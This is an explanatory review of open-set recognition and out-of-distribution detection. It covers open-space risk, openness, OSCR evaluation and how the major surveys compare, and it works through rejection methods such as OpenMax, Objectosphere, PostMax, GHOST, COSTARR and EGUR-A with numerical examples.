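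Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on three artificial two-class datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on inputs similar to the training data. None of the four neural-network methods, including the evidential one, gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data away from those inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond these datasets.

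Some recent systems combine evidential outputs with training on outliers. *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that detects unexpected objects in street scenes. The method creates outliers by combining street scenes with images from another dataset, and gives each pixel a Beta distribution, which is a Dirichlet distribution for two classes. Adding the method to a strong detector that already used outliers lowered the false-positive rate on two benchmarks, from 4.76% to 3.53% and from 7.18% to 6.87%. The rate rose slightly on two others, from 0.85% to 1.03% and from 0.09% to 0.11%. Most of the performance therefore came from the existing detector.

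## What is open-set recognition, and what do its reviews cover?

The methods so far are designed to lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Open-set recognition also needs a rule for when to reject an input. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the task its first formal definition, which depends on how much of the input space the system accepts.

### Open space and its risk

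Scheirer and colleagues started from the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. In its simplest form, it separates two classes with a flat boundary. It labels every input on one side "dog", even a raccoon, however far that input is from any dog in the training data.

They call the region far from all known data open space, $\mathcal{O}$. Let $f(x) = 1$ if the system recognises the input $x$ as a known class and 0 if it does not, and let $S$ be a large ball that contains both the open space and the training examples of that class. The open-space risk is

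$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx},$$

the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues use volume because nobody knows which unknown inputs will turn up, or how often. With no reason to prefer one label over another in open space, they treat all labels there as equally likely.

Open-set recognition then means finding the $f$ that minimises

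$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda R_{\varepsilon}(f),$$

where $R_{\varepsilon}$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Ordinary training has no term like $R_{\mathcal{O}}$.

These two terms alone do not rule out memorisation. A system that accepts only a tiny ball around each training example has no training error and no open-space risk, but it rejects nearly every new dog. The formulation therefore also needs to restrict $f$, for example by requiring it to be smooth.

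Volume is also a crude measure of danger. Most of image space consists of images that look like static, which cameras rarely produce. An image of a wolf may lie so close to those of dogs that it isn't in open space, so a system can have a low open-space risk and still accept every wolf. Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as only one possible definition of open-space risk.

### Why a confidence threshold leaves the risk unbounded

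The earlier network separates cats from dogs by a single measurement $x$, with a logit gap of $0.5x$ and training data between −3 and 3. If it accepts inputs when its confidence is at least 0.7, it accepts every $x$ above 1.7 or below −1.7. If open space starts at 3 in either direction and the ball $S$ extends to 10, 84% of the accepted range is open space. If the ball extends to 100, the figure is 99%.

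The ratio cannot exceed 1, so "unbounded" refers to the accepted region, which extends infinitely. A rule that also rejected everything beyond 5 would have an open-space risk of 61% regardless of the ball's size.

Any ReLU network whose confidence keeps rising with distance has this problem, and raising the threshold only moves the point at which it starts to accept inputs. Layer normalisation does not fix it, since confidence far away may level off above the threshold. With the Gaussian posterior in the earlier one-weight example, a threshold that accepts a familiar input also accepts everything farther out in the same direction. Meinke and Hein's CCU bounds the accepted region because its confidence approaches $1/K$ in every direction.

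*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) makes the same objection to older classifiers with a reject option. They reject inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the label is ambiguous, and become more confident farther from it. A classifier of this kind trained only on cats and dogs would reject a blurred animal that could be either, but may accept an aeroplane with high confidence.

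Some researchers use bounded open-space risk as the formal test of an open-set method. Bendale and Boult (2016), for example, proved that their OpenMax layer for deep networks meets this condition. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and accepts only inputs that fall between the two. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that this region is still unbounded in the other directions.

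### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is, based on the number of classes used in training, the number that appear in testing and the number the system has to recognise:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}.$$

Geng and colleagues noticed that this can go below zero. With 10 training classes, 15 test classes and only 3 to recognise, it gives −5%. They replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes:

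$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}}.$$

The test classes here include the known ones. With 6 known classes out of 10 test classes, openness is $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%. With 20 out of 200, it is $1 - \sqrt{40/220}$, or 57.4%. When every test class is known, openness is zero.

Published openness values need checking. For example, the CIFAR+10 benchmark has 4 known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Geng and colleagues give its openness as 24.4%, but they count only the unknown classes as test classes. Including the known classes gives 33.3%.

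Openness ignores how similar the classes are. A test with cats and dogs as the known classes is equally open whether the unknown classes are wolves and foxes or lorries and ships, though wolves and foxes are probably much harder to reject. Calculating openness also requires knowing how many unknown classes there are, which is possible in a benchmark but not in real use. Geng and colleagues therefore criticise early methods that use openness to set their rejection threshold.

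### Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes

Most experiments create unknown classes by leaving some classes of an ordinary dataset out of training. For CIFAR-10, researchers pick six classes at random, train only on those, and test on all ten. They usually average the results over five random splits. MNIST and the house-number dataset also have six known classes and four unknown ones. TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, has 20 known and 180 unknown.

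When known and unknown images come from the same source, a method can't separate them by picture quality or style. The difficulty still depends on which classes are treated as known and which as unknown. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes a more controlled split of 200 bird species. 100 species are known, and the other 100 are sorted into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard species by how many attributes they share with the known ones.

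The same protocol works for text too. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes how researchers turn collections of news articles or questions into open-set tests by treating only some of the topics as known.

A researcher who tunes the threshold on the hidden classes uses information that a real system would lack. Geng and colleagues avoid this by hiding classes a second time, within the training data. With ten known classes, they fit the model on seven and use the other three as pretend unknowns to choose the threshold, which they fix before testing. This method assumes that the real unknown classes resemble the pretend ones.

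### The open-set classification rate

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for these tests. On TinyImageNet, a system that rejects every image is right 90% of the time if the classes are equally common. AUROC avoids that problem, but it doesn't measure whether accepted inputs get the right label.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which they adapted from face recognition. For each threshold $\theta$, it plots two quantities:

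- The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known inputs for which the correct class has the highest probability and that probability exceeds $\theta$.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs to which the system gives any known class with a probability above $\theta$.

Here is an invented example with 100 known and 100 unknown inputs:

| Threshold | Known accepted | Known accepted and correctly labelled | Unknown accepted |
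|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 88 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 78 | 15 |

The last two columns give the points on the curve. At a threshold of 0, the system accepts everything, so the CCR equals the closed-set accuracy, 90%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the accepted unknown inputs to 15 but loses 12 correct answers. An ordinary ROC curve would use the second column instead, and would count every accepted known input as a success, including the two that the system mislabels at 0.9.

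Many papers report the area under the OSCR curve. Apart from ties, this is the chance that a randomly chosen known input gets the right label and scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The area therefore can't exceed the closed-set accuracy or the AUROC of the same score. In one bird-species result that Sun and Dong collected, accuracy was 86.2%, AUROC was 82.1% and the OSCR area was 75.2%.

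*GHOST* (2025) warns that the area under the curve, like AUROC, combines all thresholds, while a real system uses only one. It therefore also reports the FPR where the CCR is 95% of the closed-set accuracy. In the example, that is a CCR of 85.5%, between the last two rows. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) also prefers the curve to the alternatives, but notes that the CCR can be biased towards known classes with more test images.

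The main alternative is the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of inputs given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of inputs belonging to a class that get its label). Reviews differ in how they compute it. Sun and Dong treat all the unknown classes as one extra class. Geng and colleagues say this makes no sense because the system has no training examples of such a class, so they average only over the known classes. F-measures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

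### What the reviews cover

Other reviews cover several related tasks together. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains individual methods from all four fields. Yang and colleagues' framework also includes outlier detection, which looks for odd examples within an already complete dataset. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) updates that framework for models trained on both images and text, mainly CLIP, which can match a photograph to class names that a user types in.

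| Review | Methods up to | Scope | Main grouping of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 2019 | Open-set recognition | Discriminative or generative |
| Mahdavi and Carvalho | 2021 | Open-set recognition | Statistical or deep |
| Salehi and colleagues | 2021 | Four detection tasks | Discriminative or generative |
| Yang and colleagues | 2022 | Five detection tasks | Classification, density, distance or reconstruction |
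| Sun and Dong | 2023 | Deep open-set recognition for images | With or without the unlabelled test images in training |
| Miyai and colleagues | 2024 | Five detection tasks with vision-language models | By task |

Discriminative methods learn to tell classes apart, while generative methods model what the inputs look like. The reviews differ on where to place methods that generate artificial unknown images and train on them. Geng and colleagues call these methods generative, as do Sun and Dong, but Yang and colleagues list them under classification.

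The reviews also reach different conclusions. Geng and colleagues regard the threshold as the weak point, because almost every method sets it using known classes alone. They recommend training on other available data, such as letters when the task is to recognise digits, and making use of rejected inputs instead of just discarding them. Mahdavi and Carvalho conclude that adding a threshold to an ordinary classifier isn't enough. Salehi and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, are more concerned that separate research communities keep inventing similar methods without learning from one another. In 2023, Sun and Dong found that results on the usual small datasets had little room left to improve, and called for larger and harder tests.

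More recent surveys tend to treat open-set recognition as part of a wider subject. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives it a subsection under changes in the classes, and *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) surveys a related field.

### Where the reviews draw the boundaries

Reviews disagree about what to call a system that is trained on cats and dogs but reports only whether an animal is new, without telling cats from dogs. Yang and colleagues call this novelty detection with several known classes, because open-set recognition must also classify the known inputs. Mahdavi and Carvalho count it as one of two kinds of open-set recognition. Salehi and colleagues define novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class, so the system would be a novelty detector only if cats and dogs counted as one class.

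Anomaly detection is even harder to define. Yang and colleagues count changes in appearance, such as a scratch on a factory part, as anomalies, along with new classes. Salehi and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection because its training data may already contain some unlabelled anomalies. Neither definition requires sorting the normal inputs into classes, but *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports that plankton researchers often use the term for a task in which the system must classify known species and reject unknown ones.

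The most important dispute is over how open-set recognition relates to OOD detection. Yang and colleagues argue that the two are the same problem for classification, but that they differ in practice in three ways. Open-set tests split one dataset, while OOD tests take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets. Open-set methods avoid extra training data because it could undermine a theoretical bound on open-space risk. OOD detection also covers more kinds of task, such as classifying images that have several labels.

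Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are increasingly tested on similar kinds of data. Sun and Dong report open-set results with CIFAR-10 as the known data and other datasets as the unknown, and Miyai and colleagues describe OOD tests that split the classes of ImageNet into known and unknown.

The ban on extra data also describes the field poorly. Dhamija and colleagues trained on outliers, and both Geng and colleagues and Sun and Dong include that work in open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues list the same paper under OOD detection, as a form of outlier exposure. Geng and colleagues call the classes that supply such outliers "known unknown classes", to distinguish them from the "unknown unknown classes" that first appear in testing.

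Sun and Dong's main division also conflicts with Yang and colleagues' account of open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues place it among the tasks in which a system learns from training data before it receives any test data. Sun and Dong include methods that also learn from the unlabelled test images. These methods have access to examples of the unknown classes before they have to reject them, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of other methods.

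Open-set recognition is also sometimes confused with open-world recognition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* treats the two as the same task, but Geng and colleagues define an open-world system as one that must also choose which rejected inputs to have labelled and then learn the new classes.

Miyai and colleagues go further than Yang and colleagues and argue that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection. They counted papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models, and found 13 on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition. The count shows which name those researchers preferred, but it is little evidence about work with other models. GHOST and the plankton study both used the older name in 2025. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) also uses it, applying the task to recordings of brain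 activity, though it acknowledges that the two fields overlap substantially.

CLIP was trained on so much image and text data that it has probably already learned many of the classes treated as unknown in tests. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. A wolf is then "unknown" to a system for cats and dogs even if CLIP was trained on thousands of pictures of wolves. Scheirer and colleagues instead define unknown classes as those that first appear in testing. Rejecting a class may be much easier if the model has already learned to recognise it, so good results under the newer definition do not establish that the model can reject a class absent from its training data.

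When comparing two results, it is more useful to know where the unknown inputs came from and what the model had seen before than what the researchers called the task.

### Which review to read

Geng and colleagues are the best starting point for the formal definition and for methods from before deep learning. Mahdavi and Carvalho are more useful for a short explanation of why ordinary classifiers with a reject option fall short. Yang and colleagues are helpful for readers confused by the terminology, though the boundaries they draw between terms are tidier than those in practice.

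The review by Salehi and colleagues suits someone who wants to implement a method, because it explains the mathematics of individual methods and provides code. Sun and Dong's review has the widest collection of open-set results for deep image classifiers, with 34 methods in its main comparison. Sun and Dong took the numbers from earlier papers, which used different networks, so their tables are better for finding methods than for ranking them. For CLIP and similar models, the survey by Miyai and colleagues is the most relevant, but it only covers work up to mid-2024.

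## How do open-set methods decide to reject an input?

Most open-set methods let a network predict a class as usual, then compute a score to decide whether to accept the prediction. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method can either change how the network learns its features or compute a better score from an already trained network. A new score is easy to add, but it cannot separate images whose features overlap.

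### OpenMax

OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), replaces a trained network's softmax layer with one that has an extra output for unknown inputs. It compares the full list of logits, not just the largest, with the usual pattern for each of the highest-scoring classes. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to raise the logits for other sharks and for whales as well, but not the logit for baseballs. An unfamiliar image can produce a high hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern.

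To prepare the layer, one takes the training images of each class $j$ that the network classifies correctly and averages their logits, which gives a point $\mu_j$. One then measures how far each of these images lies from $\mu_j$, keeps only the largest distances (the tail), and fits a Weibull distribution to them. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests this type of curve. It gives an estimated probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for the class:

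$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right) \quad \text{for } d > \tau_j,$$

and zero for smaller distances. The fit determines the starting point $\tau_j$, the scale $\lambda_j$ and the shape $\kappa_j$.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. If the class in rank $i$ has the logit $v_i$ and the input lies at distance $d_i$ from that class's average, the layer subtracts

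$$\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_i(d_i)\, v_i$$

from the logit. The first factor weakens the correction for lower-ranked classes, for which the distance is less informative. The subtracted amounts add up to the logit of the unknown class, and softmax then turns all $K+1$ logits into probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

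(The printed algorithm has the exponential alone in place of $F$, which would penalise nearby inputs and spare distant ones. The accompanying text makes clear that Bendale and Boult meant $F$.)

### A worked example

Suppose a network has three classes: cat, dog and horse. In that order, the average logits are (8, 3, 0) for cats, (3, 9, 1) for dogs and (0, 2, 9) for horses. For simplicity, every class has $\tau = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. A photograph of a wolf gets the logits (2, 7, 3). With $\alpha = 3$, these invented numbers give:

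| Class | Logit | Softmax | Distance | $F$ | Subtracted | New logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7 | 97.6% | 3.0 | 0.98 | 4.58 | 2.42 | 3.9% |
| Horse | 3 | 1.8% | 8.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.5% |
| Cat | 2 | 0.7% | 7.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.5% |
| Unknown | – | – | – | – | – | 5.58 | 91.1% |

Softmax gives the wolf a probability close to 1 of being a dog, but OpenMax rejects it. The wolf's "dog" logit is a bit low and its "horse" logit a bit high, which puts it farther from the average dog than nearly all the dogs in the training data. An ordinary dog with the logits (3, 9, 2) is at a distance of 1 from the average dog, where $F$ is zero, so OpenMax leaves its "dog" logit at 9 and gives "dog" a probability of 99.8%.

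$F$ is close to 1 when an input's logits are far from every class average. With $\alpha = 10$, OpenMax then moves about 90% of the top class's logit to the unknown class, which bounds the open-space risk. But the distance is measured between logits, not pixels, so the guarantee does not cover an unusual image whose logits are close to a class average. OpenMax assumes that unknown classes produce an unusual pattern of logits, so Bendale and Boult expected it to fail on unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones.

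### ImageNet results and tail size

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet, an early image network. They used 50,000 ImageNet photographs from known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, meaningless to people, that other researchers had generated to get high-confidence predictions from a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection. OpenMax was especially good at rejecting fooling images, which made up half of the unfamiliar images, so the gain may overstate its benefit on ordinary photographs of new classes.

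The results depend on how many distances go into each class's Weibull fit. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. When they used more, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also more known ones, and the F-measure fell. They also found that values of $\alpha$ below 10 gave worse results and values above 10 gave almost no improvement. They suggest choosing these settings by a search that includes some unknown images, which a real system may not have.

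The best tail size also varies between datasets. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) found that detection of unknown handwritten digits improved as the tail grew to about 60, but large tails worked badly on a larger set of handwritten symbols. *GHOST* adds that a single mislabelled training image can dominate the fit, because the fit uses only the most extreme examples.

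### Scores from a trained network

Simpler methods need no fit and compute a score directly from the logits. One can use the confidence, the largest logit, or the energy score

$$\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right),$$

which is close to the largest logit when one class clearly leads. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this expression.) Three invented inputs show how the scores differ:

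| Logits | Confidence | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 98.7% | 10 | 10.01 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 98.7% | 5 | 5.01 |
| 9, 9, 0 | 50.0% | 9 | 9.69 |

Confidence cannot distinguish the first two inputs, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The third could be a blurred photograph of either a cat or a dog. A confidence threshold would probably reject it as unknown, while the other two scores would accept it as a known kind of animal.

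A confidence threshold relies on the network spreading its probability over several classes when the input is unknown. The largest logit and the energy score rely on unknown inputs having small logits. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier idea, the familiarity hypothesis, that such methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A wolf has fur, pointed ears and a muzzle, so it may score highly as a dog even if it also has features that no dog has.

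Nearest-neighbour methods compare an input's features with those of stored training examples. The simplest version uses the distance to the $k$th closest example, on the assumption that unknown inputs lie far from all of them. NNGuide, a more recent version, multiplies the classifier's confidence score by the input's cosine similarity to a stored subset of the training data.

*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the trained weights several times and measures how far the average prediction moves from the original one. In the paper's data, it moved more for known inputs, so the method rejects the inputs for which it moves least. An ensemble does the opposite and treats disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The difference may arise because Zhao and colleagues average the noisy predictions before comparing them with the original, so random changes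 on unknown inputs can cancel out. The method then trains two more classifiers on the test inputs it initially rejected, so it needs a whole batch of test data. The paper tests it on only three datasets, none of them images.

### Generated unknowns

Some methods create artificial images of unknown classes and train the network to recognise them. Ge and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator receives a list of numbers specifying the class, with a 1 for the desired class and 0 for the others. Once it is trained, they give it mixtures instead, such as 0.6 for "3" and 0.4 for "8". They keep an image only if an ordinary classifier does not recognise it as the class with the largest share, here "3". They then train a new network with these images as an extra class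 and apply OpenMax to it.

Generative OpenMax assumes that unknown classes share the basic properties of the known ones, which is plausible if both are handwritten characters. Ge and colleagues explicitly exclude tests with images from other datasets.

Generative OpenMax had a higher F-measure than OpenMax on digits and on 95 classes of handwritten symbols. In one setting on digits, an ordinary softmax network trained with the generated images did about as well as OpenMax, so the images were useful even without the Weibull fit. The symbols were harder to generate. The generator did not train reliably on 60 known classes, so Ge and colleagues trained it on 20 at a time, and many of the mixtures looked poor.

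In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), Neal, Olson and colleagues start from a real training image and search a generator's inputs for one that produces a similar image the classifier no longer assigns to any known class. These images lie just outside the known classes, and the method assumes that a boundary drawn there will also keep out real unknown classes. Zhao and colleagues object that generated images may not represent real unknown data.

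### Losses that shorten features

If real images from other classes are available, a method can train on them as background examples. The Entropic Open-Set loss in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* trains the network to give these images uniform probabilities, using the same penalty as outlier exposure.

Dhamija and colleagues noticed that unknown characters tended to have shorter feature vectors than known digits, and designed a second loss, Objectosphere, to increase the difference. If $h$ is the feature vector of an image, they add

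$$\lambda \max(\xi - \lVert h \rVert,\, 0)^2$$

to the loss for known images and $\lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$ for background images. The first term penalises known images whose features are shorter than a chosen length $\xi$, and the second pulls background features towards zero. If the last layer has no constant offsets, a zero feature vector makes every logit zero and every class equally likely.

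A long feature vector can still produce equal logits if it is at right angles to every class's weights, but a small change to it can give one class a clearly higher logit. A small change to a vector close to zero has little effect, which is why Dhamija and colleagues considered Objectosphere more stable than uniform probabilities alone.

Dhamija and colleagues illustrated this with a network that had only two features. They trained it to classify digits, with Latin letters as the background, and tested it on Devanagari characters. Objectosphere separated the Devanagari characters from the digits more clearly than either ordinary training or an extra class for the background. They object to an extra class because it forces all background images into one region of feature space, even those that resemble a known class.

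Both losses assume that unknown images will behave like the background images, and they work badly if the background resembles the known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that, in that case, Objectosphere and outlier exposure shortened the feature vectors of the similar known classes as well as those of the background, a failure they call magnitude collapse. On the two ImageNet tests with the most similar classes, most systems trained with these losses did worse than systems trained in the ordinary way, although the losses had worked well on small photographs.

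The collapse also occurred in an experiment with digits and a background of letters that included shapes resembling a 1 or a 9. The share of 1s that the system accepted and labelled correctly ranged from 58.1% to 88.7%, depending on which of the two losses and which score it used. For digits other than 1 and 9, the share was above 96.7%.

An extra class avoided the collapse. Its training loss rewards high probability for the correct output, whether that is "dog" or "background", and high probability requires a large logit gap. With ten outputs, a lead of

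$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + \log 9 \approx 6.8$$

over every other output guarantees 99% confidence. If each unit of feature length adds 0.5 to the lead, the features need a length of about 13.6. Training therefore keeps the features long for known and background images alike. Dhamija and colleagues' objection to the extra class may still be right, but on ImageNet it mattered less than magnitude collapse.

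### Prototypes and reciprocal points

A prototype is a learned point in feature space that represents a class. Training pulls the features of dog images towards the "dog" prototype, and the system rejects inputs whose features are far from every prototype. This assumes that unknown inputs land far from the prototypes, but training does nothing to ensure that they do. In *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) point out that a prototype may settle in a region where unknown inputs fall.

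Some open-set methods use reciprocal points, first proposed in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020). The reciprocal point for "dog" represents everything that is not a dog. Training pushes the features of dogs away from this point, and the network assigns an input to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away. Another loss term limits how far each class can move from its reciprocal point, which keeps the features within a bounded region. The known classes end up around the edge of this region, leaving the middle for unknown inputs.

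This design relies on the same assumption as Objectosphere, that unknown images have short feature vectors. The method can also train a generator to produce realistic images whose features lie close to the reciprocal points, so that the classifier trains on examples from the middle region.

### PostMax and the length of features

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in several large networks trained on ImageNet, where unknown images generally had longer feature vectors than known ones. They explain that an unknown image can strongly activate features that are usually weak in the predicted class. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), they therefore divide the largest logit by the length of the feature vector:

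$$\ell = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Apart from the effect of the constant offset, the resulting score depends only on the class and the direction of the features.

For one ImageNet class, 20 known images had an average feature length of 3.48 and an average score of 2.64. Images from five unfamiliar datasets that the network had assigned to the same class had average lengths of 5.26 to 5.92 and average scores of 1.49 to 1.84. Multiplying length by score suggests that the original logits were about 8 to 10 in both groups, so the logits alone would hardly have separated known images from unfamiliar ones.

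PostMax then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, another curve from extreme-value theory, to the scores of all correctly classified training images. It uses this curve to convert each score into a number between 0 and 1. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, except that very low ones may all become zero, so any improvement in AUROC comes from the division. Unlike OpenMax, PostMax does not require choosing a tail size.

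Rabinowitz and colleagues object that unknown images do not always have longer features than known ones, and that the division would make results worse where their features are shorter. In newer work by van den Bergh and colleagues, networks with an extra class gave unknown images shorter features than known ones, yet PostMax raised the area under the OSCR curve by 8.3 points on the hardest ImageNet test. This suggests that the direction of a feature vector can be informative even when unknown images do not have longer features. With Objectosphere, PostMax lowered the result by 1.2 points, probably because direction is unreliable when the vector is close to zero.

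### GHOST

*GHOST* makes no assumption about whether unknown images have long or short features. For each class, it calculates the mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$ of every feature $d$ over the correctly classified training images. For a new input with features $h_d$, it adds up how unusual each feature is for the predicted class and divides that class's logit $z$ by the total:

$$s = \sum_d \frac{|h_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{z}{s}.$$

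A feature two standard deviations above or below its mean adds 2 to the total. The method assumes that an unknown image will differ from the predicted class in enough individual features. It has no settings to tune, and one mislabelled training image has much less influence on a mean than on a Weibull fit.

GHOST (Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique) treats each feature as roughly Gaussian within a class. A statistical test rejected this assumption for about 3% of the distributions in the two main networks and for 8% in an older one. The test included a correction that should make false alarms rare, so most of these distributions are probably not Gaussian. But the score needs only a reasonable centre and scale for each feature, so a few non-Gaussian features should do little harm. Treating the features separately could be a bigger limitation, because it can miss an unusual combination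 of individually typical values.

*GHOST* presents its score as consistent with formal open-set theory, because a larger total lowers the score. But when an input to a ReLU network moves far out along a ray, the logit and the total both grow in proportion to distance, so the score levels off instead of falling to zero. The system rejects these inputs only if its threshold is above that level.

Modelling each class separately also reduced the variation between classes in the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. On one dataset, with the threshold set to accept 10% of unknown images, the standard deviation of this share between classes was 21% of the mean with *GHOST* and 45% with a confidence threshold.

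### COSTARR

COSTARR uses information that the last layer discards. If the "dog" class gives a feature a weight of 0.01, an extreme value of 10 adds only 0.1 to the "dog" logit. But the feature may matter for other classes, and its extreme value could be a sign that the image does not show a dog. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore argue that a score should use the features both before and after the last layer multiplies them by its weights.

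For the predicted class $m$, with weights $w_m$, COSTARR joins the features $h$ and the weighted features $h \odot w_m$ (each feature times its weight) into one long vector $c$. It compares this with the average vector $\bar{c}_m$ of the correctly classified training images in that class:

$$\text{score} = \tilde{z} \cdot \frac{1 + \cos(c, \bar{c}_m)}{2},$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method assumes that an unknown image will have the wrong balance of features, including those that the predicted class ignores. For one class, known images had an average logit of 8.96 and the most confident unknown images 8.14. The average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37, a much clearer difference.

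Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the area under the OSCR curve, in percent, on NINCO, a collection of photographs chosen to contain no ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 is an older network, and the other two are large and recent.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostMax | 62.4 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
| Weighted features only | 36.5 | 77.2 | 80.7 |
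| Original features only | 68.1 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Both, without the logit | 69.0 | 77.5 | 80.9 |
| COSTARR | 69.9 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

The original features alone come within two points of the full method on every network. This supports the idea that they contain useful information, but it is weak evidence that a score needs both kinds. The reduced versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so worse classification may account for part of the difference.

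### Checking the evidence for the predicted class

A wolf may resemble dogs so strongly that most scores accept it. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, try to catch such inputs with a method called EGUR-A, which runs four checks on the predicted class:

- whether the input is close enough to training examples of that class
- whether it is clearly farther from every other class
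- whether most of its nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class
- whether it is clearly closer to the average of that class than to any other average

Each check gives a value between 0 and 1, and EGUR-A takes the lowest, so a good result on one check cannot make up for failing another. It combines this value with a residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The method therefore assumes that an unknown input will fail at least one check or have a large residual.

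The table shows the share of unknown images that each method accepted, counting only images on which the classifier was at least 90% confident. ViM is an earlier score that also uses the residual. All three methods rejected the same share of known images.

| Dataset | Known images rejected | Confidence | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
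| ImageNet | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest in each case, but it also rejected about 70% of the known aircraft. The four checks helped most on birds. On aircraft and ImageNet, ViM was nearly as good, and on ImageNet the residual alone did slightly better than EGUR-A, at 32.3%.

EGUR-A sets the balance between the checks and the residual without using unknown images. But its rule for doing so includes a fixed shift towards the residual. Chen and colleagues justify this shift partly by its effect on unknown aircraft, so their choice of rule drew on some knowledge of unknown images.

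### Choosing the threshold

A good score can still lead to bad decisions if the threshold is wrong. Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy to test both together. To compute it, one picks the threshold that handles the most images correctly on a validation set of known images and stand-in unknown ones, then measures the share of images handled correctly at that same threshold in a test with different unknown classes.

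*Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) used this measure for text. With the language model BERT, COSTARR scored 0.319 and plain confidence 0.320. With GPT-2, they scored 0.303 and 0.320. The paper presents COSTARR's wider range of working thresholds as an advantage, but stretching or compressing the score's scale changes that range without changing which inputs the system can separate.

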